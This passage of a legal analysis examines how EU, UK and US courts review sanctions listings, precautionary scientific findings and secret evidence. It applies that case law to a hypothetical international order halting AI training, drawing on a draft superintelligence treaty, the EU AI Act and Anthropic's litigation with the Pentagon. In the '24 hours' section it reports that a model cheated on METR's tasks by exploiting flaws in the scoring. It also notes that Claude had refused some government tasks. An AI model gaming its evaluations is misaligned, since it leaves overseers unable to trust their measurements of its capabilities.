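Istrefi argues that the EU courts then lost influence by accepting nothing less than a court, which the Security Council will not create. He relies mainly on Prost, who said in March 2015 that the court's failure to recognise her office "had a damaging effect" on governments' political motivation to maintain and expand it. Tzanakopoulos accepts that the courts had brought about some progress, but likewise warned that they might now cause the Council to regress. Istrefi prefers the Strasbourg court's lighter check for arbitrariness in Al-Dulimi's case, partly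 because Switzerland responded by looking for ways to improve its procedures. By his own account, however, the Swiss government had ordered that work three months before the Grand Chamber ruled.

The regression Prost described has not happened, though her account deserves weight because she knew the governments involved. The Council has repeatedly renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate. In June 2024, Resolution 2744 extended it for three years and gave petitioners access to a redacted copy of the full report instead of a summary. States still apply the Al-Qaida list, and the EU still copies new names from it within days. The courts also continued to have influence after 2013. Biersteker and van den Herik trace the long campaign that led to Resolution 2744 partly to a 2018 United Nations University study, which warned of growing litigation from people who could not use the Ombudsperson.

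The prediction about expansion has held up better. The Ombudsperson still covers only one list, and when the Council reformed the procedure for the others, it did not include a power to make recommendations. After 2013, a government that opposed independent review could argue that the EU courts would not defer to even the best UN procedure. But permanent members have their own reasons to keep control of lists that concern Iran, North Korea or Libya, and they would probably have resisted expansion whatever the EU judges had written. The Ombudsperson's current mandate runs until June 2027, when the Council will have to decide again how much independent review to accept.

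## How do courts judge findings that rest on disputed science or secret evidence?

While a terrorist listing depends mostly on what someone has done, such as hiring a particular man or funding a particular group, the finding behind an order to halt AI training would depend on a prediction of what the system could do if training continued. Part of the evidence for that prediction might be secret. No court is known to have reviewed such a finding, but judges have long reviewed official forecasts about mergers, pesticides and nuclear waste, and terrorism and immigration cases have produced rules on secret evidence.

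### The Munich microscope

The Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope around 1980. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs first let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded 31,110 marks. In 1983 the European Commission supported the demand by deciding that a Philips model was equivalent.

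At the time, EU judges struck down such technical decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that this protected importers enough and referred the case to Luxembourg. In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice left the Commission its room for technical judgement, but held that procedural rights matter even more where an authority has such room. The authority must examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, let the affected person state their views, and give adequate reasons. Otherwise judges cannot check whether the decision had any basis in fact and law.

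The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other information about the instruments. Yet nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university could not address the experts, although it knew best what its research required. The Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The judges declared the new decision invalid without deciding whether the Philips microscope was as good as the Japanese one.

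A government that carried out a halt finding would be in much the same position as the Commission, because it would probably depend on the international body's experts. Under the Munich case, it could rely on them, but a court could ask who they were, whether they were competent on the disputed point and whether the developer had been able to respond to them.

### A forecast about cartons and bottles

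The Munich judges said little about how strong the evidence must be. The test for that came from a merger case. Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, wanted to combine with Sidel, a French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the deal because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines, through tied sales, loyalty rebates or very low prices. It expected the merged company to dominate the bottling equipment market by 2005.

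The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond checking for manifest errors. It lost. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the judges accepted that the Commission has discretion over economic questions but held that courts must still check its evidence in three ways:

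- The evidence must be factually accurate, reliable and consistent.
- It must include all the information needed to assess a complex situation.
- It must be capable of supporting the conclusion drawn from it.

The court thought this check especially necessary for predictions. The Commission's forecast depended on a chain of events, spread over several years, whose links were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of its evidence mattered more than usual. That evidence had to make the predicted development plausible, but it did not have to prove that the harm would occur.

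The Commission's evidence fell short on fairly specific points. For example, the Commission claimed that bottle-making machines for sensitive drinks such as juice were a distinct product. The lower court agreed that a combined machine designed for fizzy drinks cannot fill juice bottles, but found this did not show that ordinary bottle-making machines were also specialised. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the Court of Justice endorsed the lower court's description of the evidence as insufficient, incomplete and inconsistent.

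The judges also held that the Commission could not automatically reject promises about future conduct as a solution. A developer could cite that ruling if it had offered to limit a training run or accept outside monitoring and the authority ordered a halt without considering the offer.

### Acting before the science is settled

EU law is more favourable to authorities when the danger is to health or the environment. Under the precautionary principle, they may restrict an activity while the existence or extent of the risk is still uncertain. The courts have had to decide how much evidence of a risk is enough to justify a restriction.

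The 2002 case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the EU Council withdrew its authorisation, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued for annulment, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a German Law Journal article on the case. The Council had acted without waiting for the report of an EU working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due in mid-1999.

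The Court of First Instance rejected Pfizer's challenge to the ban on virginiamycin, even though the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. The court held that political institutions may depart from a scientific opinion if they give specific reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council had done so, partly by using observations in the committee's own analysis and reports from other expert bodies. There was evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans, and the Council did not have to wait until resistance had harmed patients.

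The court also held that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that no scientific work supports. The authority needs a risk assessment based on the best data available, even if that assessment can't be conclusive. According to the UN Environment Programme's abstract of the case, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

Pfizer had also asked the court to suspend the ban during the litigation. The court's president refused in 1999 because a risk from resistance could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences, according to a press release of the European Court of Justice. Pfizer therefore lost its European market for the product before the court ruled on the merits, and would have lost it for those years even if it had won.

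#### Bees and the burden of proof

The 2021 case concerned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. The EU had approved three of them, but in 2013 the Commission restricted their use because of new concerns about bees. Bayer argued that the assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was rushed and incomplete, and that the Commission should have let the company produce the missing data first. Bayer lost at first instance in 2018 and again on appeal.

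In Bayer's case, the European Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment when the precautionary principle applies, because the principle exists for when the science is uncertain. The Commission did not have to wait for ongoing studies before deciding, and it did not need stronger evidence against a product it had already approved than against a new one. Bayer had been able to comment several times, and its right to a hearing did not include time to carry out new research.

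Bayer also objected that EFSA had used its own scientific opinion instead of the official testing guidelines. The judges saw no error, because EFSA had found weaknesses in the guidelines that could hide risks. This ruling is sensible for pesticides and could matter for AI, where methods of measuring dangerous capabilities change faster than official guidance.

The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria. Bayer then had to show that they did. A Bayer spokesperson complained in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) that this gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals "upon the slightest evidence". That is overstated, since slight evidence would not be solid and convincing, but it does become hard for a producer to win once reasonable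 doubt exists.

The pesticide legislation shifted the burden of proof by requiring the producer to show that a substance is safe enough to be approved. A merger, by contrast, may go ahead unless the Commission shows that it would harm competition. A halt finding could resemble either. If developers needed a licence to train above a certain level, the law could require them to prove safety. If training were lawful until a body found that a capability trigger had been reached, a court would be more likely to leave the burden on the authority, as the Kadi test does.

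Judges would probably accept the precautionary principle in AI cases where the feared harm is to human life or health, though its reach beyond health and the environment is less settled. Even then, the body would need evidence about the specific kind of system. Tests showing that a dangerous ability grew with computing power in earlier models would be a scientific basis for a forecast. A general argument that more capable models might be dangerous would be closer to the conjecture that the 2002 judgment ruled out.

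### Predictions in American courts

US courts start from a similar point and seldom second-guess an agency's technical forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. This was a prediction, since no permanent storage site had been built. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption and said that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

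The same month, the Court struck down an agency decision about car safety. The Reagan administration had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the justices found the decision poorly reasoned because the agency had never considered an obvious alternative, requiring airbags alone. The two rulings are consistent, because the nuclear agency had disclosed and explained its doubtful prediction, while the car safety agency had left a gap in its reasoning.

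A third case is less favourable to precaution than the EU judgments. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The agency had no good evidence of harm at ten parts and assumed that no exposure was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. The leading opinion allowed the agency to lean towards caution when the science was uncertain, but only after it had found that the existing level posed a significant risk. That requirement came from the agency's statute, so Congress could set a lower threshold for AI.

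*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on agencies that use AI to make decisions, describes the current US Supreme Court as sceptical of claims to deference based on expertise. It proposes "deference to audit" instead, under which judges would ask whether an agency had tested and documented its AI system, but would not review whether its conclusions were correct. This approach would also suit findings used to justify a halt to AI training, because a judge can more easily check whether testers followed and recorded a sound method than whether a model is dangerous.

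The Supreme Court's scepticism may be narrower than that description suggests. In 2024 it ended deference to agencies on the legal question of what statutes mean. In May 2025, in a dispute over a proposed railway in Utah, it repeated that judges should be most deferential towards predictive and scientific judgements, which is consistent with the weight it gave to national security predictions in the TikTok case. An American developer would therefore do better to argue that the evaluation criteria were unexplained or changed without notice than to dispute the science. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the ban on arbitrary and capricious action must apply to every aspect of AI regulation, and warns that ordinary rule-making will be too slow to keep up with improving algorithms. An agency that skips ordinary rule-making in an emergency must still be able to explain its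 criteria.

### How much of a secret case must the person hear?

The judge sees closed evidence but the affected party does not, so nobody in court may be able to challenge it. Since 1997, Britain has used special advocates, security-cleared lawyers whom the government's law officers appoint to represent the excluded person's interests. A special advocate reads the secret file, argues for more of it to be disclosed and cross-examines the officials. After reading the file, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the person without the court's permission. An advocate who learns that a suspect was said to be in a certain flat on a certain day may therefore be unable to ask him where he was.

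In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court considered whether special advocates were enough to make a hearing fair. Britain had detained foreign terrorist suspects without trial after the attacks of September 2001. The judges called special advocates valuable but held that they could do their job only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct them usefully. If the case disclosed to the detainee consisted of general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret material, the hearing was unfair. Lawyers call the minimum that must be disclosed "the gist".

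The judges then applied this test to each man. Some knew the details of meetings they had allegedly attended or equipment they had allegedly bought, so they could answer. Others were accused of raising money for groups linked to Al-Qaida. They could see evidence that large sums had moved through bank accounts, but the alleged link to terrorism was secret. The court found a breach for four detainees, including two accused of fundraising. Much of a secret case can therefore stay closed, but the government has to disclose the allegation that connects ordinary facts to the danger.

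The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar minimum in *ZZ* (June 2013), six weeks before the final Kadi judgment. ZZ, who had French and Algerian nationality, had lived in Britain for years with his British wife. In 2005 the British government refused to let him back in on security grounds, and he lost his appeal in a tribunal whose open judgment told him very little. The Court of Justice held that a state may keep evidence secret if disclosure would endanger its security, for example by exposing a source, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision.

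The European Court of Human Rights gives weaker protection when the stakes are lower. In *Regner* (2017), the Czech authorities withdrew a defence official's security clearance on the basis of a classified document that he never saw. By ten votes to seven, the Grand Chamber found no breach, because the Czech judges had read the document and could annul the decision. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the court, objected that the ruling let judges also act as defence lawyers, testing evidence for a man who did not know what it alleged. The objection is convincing, because a judge can spot an inconsistency in a file but cannot supply an innocent explanation that only the affected person knows.

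Practice in national courts varies more than these rulings suggest. *Comparative Study on Access to Classified Data in National Security-Related Immigration Cases* (Wahl, 2024) summarises research on 25 EU countries, where foreign nationals usually saw the classified information against them only in exceptional cases and to a limited extent. An earlier study of seven countries for the European Parliament, *National Security and Secret Evidence in Legislation and before the Courts*, concluded that secrecy significantly hindered judges in most of them.

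A company facing a halt order would have less at stake than a detainee, so the European Court of Human Rights might follow *Regner*. In the EU, the company could rely on the stronger rule in *ZZ* and on Kadi's case, which treated a summary of the secret evidence as a way to reconcile secrecy with a fair hearing. In the United States, *Ralls* would entitle it only to the unclassified evidence.

### The EU's procedure for secret material

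For years the EU courts had no procedure for evidence that a government would show only to the judges, so a government had to disclose its material to the other side or risk losing. Article 105 of the *Rules of Procedure of the General Court* (2015) introduced a closed procedure, which the EU General Court completed with its *Security rules applicable to information or material produced* (2016). A party can use the procedure for material that concerns the security of the EU or a member state, or the conduct of their international relations, and the court can also order a party to produce such material.

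The judges handle a request for secrecy much as the 2013 Kadi judgment required, and may order the party making it to give the other side a summary. That party can withdraw its material if it objects to the order. The judges may rely on material that the other side has never seen only if it is essential to the case, and only as far as strictly necessary. They must also take into account that the other side could not reply to it. The procedure has no special advocates.

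In *Closed evidence in EU courts*, the legal scholars Abazi and Eckes argue that this last step breaches the European Convention on Human Rights whenever it keeps even the essence of the evidence from the person. They seem right about the wording, which does not guarantee a summary. But *ZZ* rests on the EU's charter of fundamental rights, which ranks above the General Court's procedural rules. The General Court would therefore run a considerable risk of reversal on appeal if it upheld a measure without disclosing the essence of the grounds.

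The practice rules of the EU General Court (2025) still provide for the procedure, but there seems to be no published count of how often the court has used it. The procedure helps only if a government is willing to share its secrets with the court, so it does not remove the main obstacle in Kadi's case.

#### Commercial secrets

Trade secrets are easier to handle than intelligence. In *Varec* (2008), a Belgian company that had lost a contract to supply tank track links wanted to see its rival's technical plans. The EU's Court of Justice held that the right to see the other side's evidence must be balanced against protecting business secrets, but that the reviewing body must have the complete file. Many courts also let a party's outside lawyers and independent experts read a rival's documents if they promise not to share the contents with that party.

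Much of the evidence for a halt finding would come from the developer's own model, which the developer can already examine. Secrecy would become a problem if the body relied on a rival's model for comparison, or wanted to withhold its test questions so that nobody could train a model to pass them. A court could let the developer's outside experts inspect the rival's model and the test questions.

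### Missing reasons and unequal treatment

The scientific cases suggest that a developer would seldom win by arguing that the experts had misjudged a difficult question. It would have a much better chance if the authority had given no real reasons, or had treated it worse than a competitor in the same position. Two sanctions cases show that a government's position on those points can be weak even when it invokes national security.

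In February 2023 the EU listed MegaFon, a Russian telecoms operator, as a supporter of Russia's military industry, which barred EU firms from selling it certain sensitive technology. When MegaFon asked for reasons and evidence, the EU Council referred it back to the listing criterion. In January 2025 the General Court upheld the listing. According to EUobserver's *EU can sanction Russians without warning, court says*, the judges held, as in Kadi's case, that the EU need not hear a company before first listing it. They also let the Council rely on the supposedly common knowledge that a big telecoms operator supports the military in wartime.

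Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to overturn that ruling, as Global Sanctions' *AG Biondi opinion in MegaFon* (2026) reported in September. He said the EU Council had to explain why MegaFon met the criterion, rather than wait until it was defending itself in court. The Council had not included the supposedly well-known fact in its reasons. The opinion isn't binding, and the Court of Justice had not yet ruled. If it agrees, an EU order that stated only that a developer had reached the capability trigger would be just as vulnerable, however good the evidence.

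Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, won on both of the complaints that a singled-out company is likely to make. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered all financial firms in the United Kingdom to stop dealing with the bank because it had provided services to companies connected with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank had no hearing before the order shut it out of the British market.

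In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that barred an Iranian bank from the UK financial market. Six of the nine justices held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond first, since it would have been practical to do so. Five also found the order arbitrary and disproportionate. Lord Sumption accepted that ministers deserve wide latitude in judging a nuclear threat. But he found that customers of any Iranian bank might use its services for the nuclear programme, and that the Treasury had not justified leaving the other banks free to trade in London.

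The four dissenters on this second point thought that restricting one bank could still hinder the programme, even if others remained open. That view is reasonable, and because the majority prevailed by one vote, another court might accept it. But the majority required the Treasury to give a reason for treating Bank Mellat differently, not to act against every bank at once. The Treasury might have met that requirement with evidence that Bank Mellat was more heavily involved or less careful than its competitors.

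The case was also the first in which the Supreme Court held a closed hearing. The Treasury wanted the justices to read a secret part of the trial judge's ruling, and six of them agreed that they had the power to. Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that reading it had been pointless, because nothing in it affected their reasoning. Judges should therefore be wary when a government says a secret file will answer an objection.

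An authority that halted one developer while a rival trained a comparable model would need a reason for treating them differently, based on the models or the companies' safeguards. If it did not hear the developer first, it might need a reason for that too. Fear that the developer would rush to finish the run or copy the model abroad could be a good reason, if the authority had evidence for it at the time. Bank Mellat later sued the Treasury for damages, and the two sides settled in 2019.

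## Could an AI developer challenge an international halt finding?

By late November 2026, no international body was known to have the power to order AI training to stop. Governments had discussed AI weapons for more than a decade without even agreeing to negotiate binding limits on them. A week of UN talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed.

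An AI developer has no international halt finding to challenge yet, because there have only been appeals to limit training. In September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, but wrote that the situation required "practical solutions".

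### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty. An earlier research agenda from the institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and left its institutional design among some 400 questions for research.

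The draft sets up an Executive Council to govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring under a director-general whom the Council appoints and can recall. Either country can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site before it starts. If monitoring then reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

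That last power is very close to a halt finding. The clause does not define "worrisome", set a time limit, or give the company a right to see the evidence and reply. The paper favors basing all the limits on capability in principle, but it uses computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

All these duties fall on states. Each state promises not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits and must find its own legal means of enforcement. For the United States, the paper cites the laws Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and the government's power to take property for public use with compensation.

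The dispute process is for states too. The draft's opening article commits the parties to using it to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", such as disabling the chips of a party that persists in breaking the agreement. An American or Chinese company could still informally ask its own government to veto a pause, but a French or British company could not, because its government would have no seat on the Council at first. EU judges would be unlikely to consider this arrangement equivalent to their own protection, since it has the same faults as the UN delisting procedure they rejected in 2008.

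### One developer or every developer

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is a general cap that depends on a count of operations, while a pause order depends on facts about one model. Courts give a company more rights against an individual order than against a general one, which affects both who can sue and what they can argue.

In the United States, the distinction between individual and general measures goes back to two Supreme Court cases from Denver. In 1908 the Court held that the city could not charge landowners for paving their street without giving them a hearing. In 1915 it held that the state could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent without a hearing, because the increase did not depend on facts about any particular owner. A developer facing a general cap would therefore have no constitutional right to a hearing of its own.

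In the EU, whether a measure names its target mainly affects access to the court. Kadi could sue directly because the regulation named him. In 2013 the Court of Justice refused to hear a direct challenge by Inuit seal hunters and traders to an EU law banning most seal products, because the law did not single them out. They could challenge it only indirectly, through a later implementing measure or a national court. An AI developer contesting a cap in EU legislation would probably have to take the same route.

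The draft treaty's power to pause a "class" of training runs falls between these categories. Few companies train the most capable models, so a class might contain only one run. A court would probably ask whether the reasons for the pause applied to any such run or came from tests of a particular model. If they came from tests of a particular model, its developer should still get a hearing, even if the order describes its target as a class.

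A compute cap leaves less to argue about, but the count can still be ambiguous because the same training run yields different FLOP totals depending on the numerical precision of the calculations. Scher and colleagues dealt with this in advance by providing two counting methods and using whichever gives the higher figure.

### Finding a legal basis

The developer's lawyers would first check whether any law let the authority stop the run. The EU has the most relevant legislation, the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

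The Act does not, however, apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep a finished model off the EU market, but it has no express power to stop the training of a new one. It might claim the power to stop further training of a model already on sale, as a way to reduce that model's risks, but this would stretch the text considerably.

The EU AI Act shows what protection EU lawmakers thought a developer should have. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not, and can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission restricts its model, though in urgent cases it is heard afterwards. It can challenge the decision in the General Court. The Commission can also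 fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the judges can cancel the fine or change the amount. No judgment on these powers was known by late November 2026.

EU sanctions might reach further. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU Council used them to ban broadcasts by RT France, a France-based company financed by the Russian state, and the General Court upheld the ban that July. Sanctions can therefore stop a business inside the EU, but an ordinary European AI laboratory would have no comparable link to a hostile government. A new law would be a safer legal basis for a halt. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld a law that let an EU agency ban short selling (betting on falling prices) in a financial emergency, partly because the law set precise conditions that judges could check. A power to pause training over "worrisome"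 capabilities would have trouble meeting that standard.

British ministers could turn to the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which covers international obligations but mostly limits ministers to specific tools such as asset freezes and trade restrictions. It gives them wider scope only for UN obligations. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets them prohibit particular activities, but the regulations lapse after 30 days, and ministers would then have to remake them or ask Parliament for a new statute. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can declare it incompatible with human rights.

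In the United States, a president who ordered a halt without a statute would face the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that Harry Truman had no authority to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress could grant the power to order a halt with or without a treaty. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. The bill was only a proposal, but a similar statute would remove a developer's simplest argument, that the president lacked authority.

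### Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon

The closest real litigation to such a challenge began in March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. His department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth issued a designation under each of two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

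Anthropic won the case in California. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system, did not cover the company. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She issued a permanent injunction.

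Anthropic then lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. The second statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved. The facts were the same in both cases, so much of the difference in outcome came from how each statute defined risk. A developer challenging a halt would likewise depend heavily on how its legislature had defined the conditions for ordering one.

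The D.C. Circuit's treatment of procedure should worry such a developer more. The department had skipped steps that the statute requires before an exclusion, but the majority called this harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the constitutional claim failed because the department had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons and let it contest the decision.

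Courts elsewhere have similar rules. In Britain, a judge must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The EU test is easier to meet, because a person denied a hearing need only show that the outcome could have been different. In all three places, a developer that complains it was denied a hearing should be ready to explain what it would have said.

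Anthropic also won a factual point, though it did not win the case. The government had claimed that the company could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Anthropic called this "a demonstrably false premise" in a brief quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, and the government dropped the claim. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and its ability to supply updates. It also cited government tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

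Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

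The case is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a halt, because the Pentagon was deciding what it and its contractors would use, and judges usually give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A halt would be regulation, since it would stop a company from training AI on its own computers. But a government acting to prevent a catastrophe would have a weightier reason than one that disliked a contract term, so courts might defer to it at least as much.

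### A trigger at 24 hours

Suppose a treaty sets its capability trigger at a task horizon of 24 hours, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 24 hours. The international body finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has reached the trigger, and a national authority orders the company to stop training a successor.

In June 2026 METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, which is less than half the trigger, and counting them as successes gives the highest, which is more than eleven times the trigger.

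All three figures could be correct, because they measure different things. If the treaty specified how to score cheating, the judge would simply apply that rule. If it did not, the developer would argue that a model that cheats has not completed the task, so its horizon is 11.3 hours and the trigger has not been reached. That reading is closer to the treaty's wording, but the authority's would be closer to its purpose. The authority would answer that the trigger exists to detect danger, and that a model able to defeat its examiners might well be capable of the task too.

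The measurements have another weakness. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 24-hour trigger would be outside the range it considered reliable. A developer in the EU would cite the *Tetra Laval* test, which requires evidence to be reliable and capable of supporting the conclusion. The authority could reply that a precautionary approach doesn't require certainty. That reply would be more convincing if other tests supported the same conclusion.

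The General Court has already ruled on a dispute over whether a company had crossed a numerical threshold. EU law imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, put its figure at about 30 million by counting only a share of its visitors, while the Commission counted more than 83 million. In September 2025 the court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not.

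An authority would cite this ruling to justify the higher figure, but the ruling helps the authority only if the doubt comes from data that the developer holds and cannot sort out. METR's three figures differ because of a scoring choice, which the authority must explain. An EU court would therefore probably annul a finding that said only that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 24 hours. It would probably uphold the finding if the body had chosen its scoring rule before seeing the results, given a reason for the rule and applied it to rival models.

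An American judge would also look for an explanation, and would be more likely to accept one written for national security purposes. But American judges no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means. If Congress had copied the 24-hour trigger into law without defining cheating, a court might decide for itself what counts as completing a task. A British court would probably treat the science much as an American court would, but since *Bank Mellat* it would closely examine any difference in treatment between OpenAI and a competitor.

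The lack of a hearing would matter more here than it did in Anthropic's case. OpenAI could point to a specific argument it would have made, that the finding depended on a scoring rule nobody had announced, so it would be difficult to call the omission harmless.

Basing the finding on computation instead of capability would avoid most of this argument, though computation is a weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the same trade-off for the conditions that would end a halt, because conditions that track the real risk are hard to verify and easier substitutes may track it poorly.

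### Is the harm out of proportion?

A developer could accept the finding and still argue that the halt was disproportionate to what it achieved. In the EU, it would base this argument on the rights to property and to conduct a business. It would ask why the authority had not instead allowed a smaller run, required outside monitoring or banned the model's release. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, it could add that the AI Act presumes systemic risk only at ten times that amount, and even then lets companies continue under supervision. This is a good point, but lawmakers may change their minds, and a given amount of computation becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

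The proportionality argument is harder to win in Britain. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to uphold an asset freeze on Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with ties to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. The majority held that judges must assess proportionality themselves but should give ministers wide latitude on foreign policy and security. American courts have no general proportionality test for business regulation, so a developer there would need a statute that required the authority to try milder measures. Even that might not be enough, because the majority in Anthropic's second case found that the Pentagon had met such a requirement.

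A long halt would be harder for the authority to defend in most courts. The draft treaty is intended to allow a halt that could last for decades, and its pause orders have no end date. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out the conditions under which it would end. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. Judges doubted that the freeze on Kadi's assets was still temporary after nearly ten years, and a model can lose its commercial value much sooner.

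### What is known about China

Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, so a developer could in principle contest an order addressed to it. But the courts cannot hear cases about acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs, or direct challenges to regulations and other generally applicable orders. A developer therefore could not directly challenge a general cap, and might not be able to challenge an order carrying out an international agreement. Filing a suit does not normally suspend the order.

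China's 2023 law on foreign relations provides for carrying out binding Security Council sanctions, but it gives the people affected no special remedy. No Chinese developer is known to have challenged an order to stop training, so we can largely only guess how a court would decide such a case. Under the draft treaty, a company's best hope would be to persuade the Chinese government to use its veto. This would worry American and European developers, because a court judgment might free them while only a government decision restrained their Chinese rivals.

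### Would judges defer?

The case for deference is that a halt finding would be a prediction about a technology few judges understand, made by specialists whom governments had agreed to trust. Wrongly annulling it could do far more harm, perhaps irreversibly, than the loss of money and time a company would suffer if it were wrongly upheld. Different rulings in different countries would also undo an agreement that works only if everyone stops. The US Supreme Court accepted the government's predictions about TikTok, and the panel in Anthropic's case did much the same for the Pentagon.

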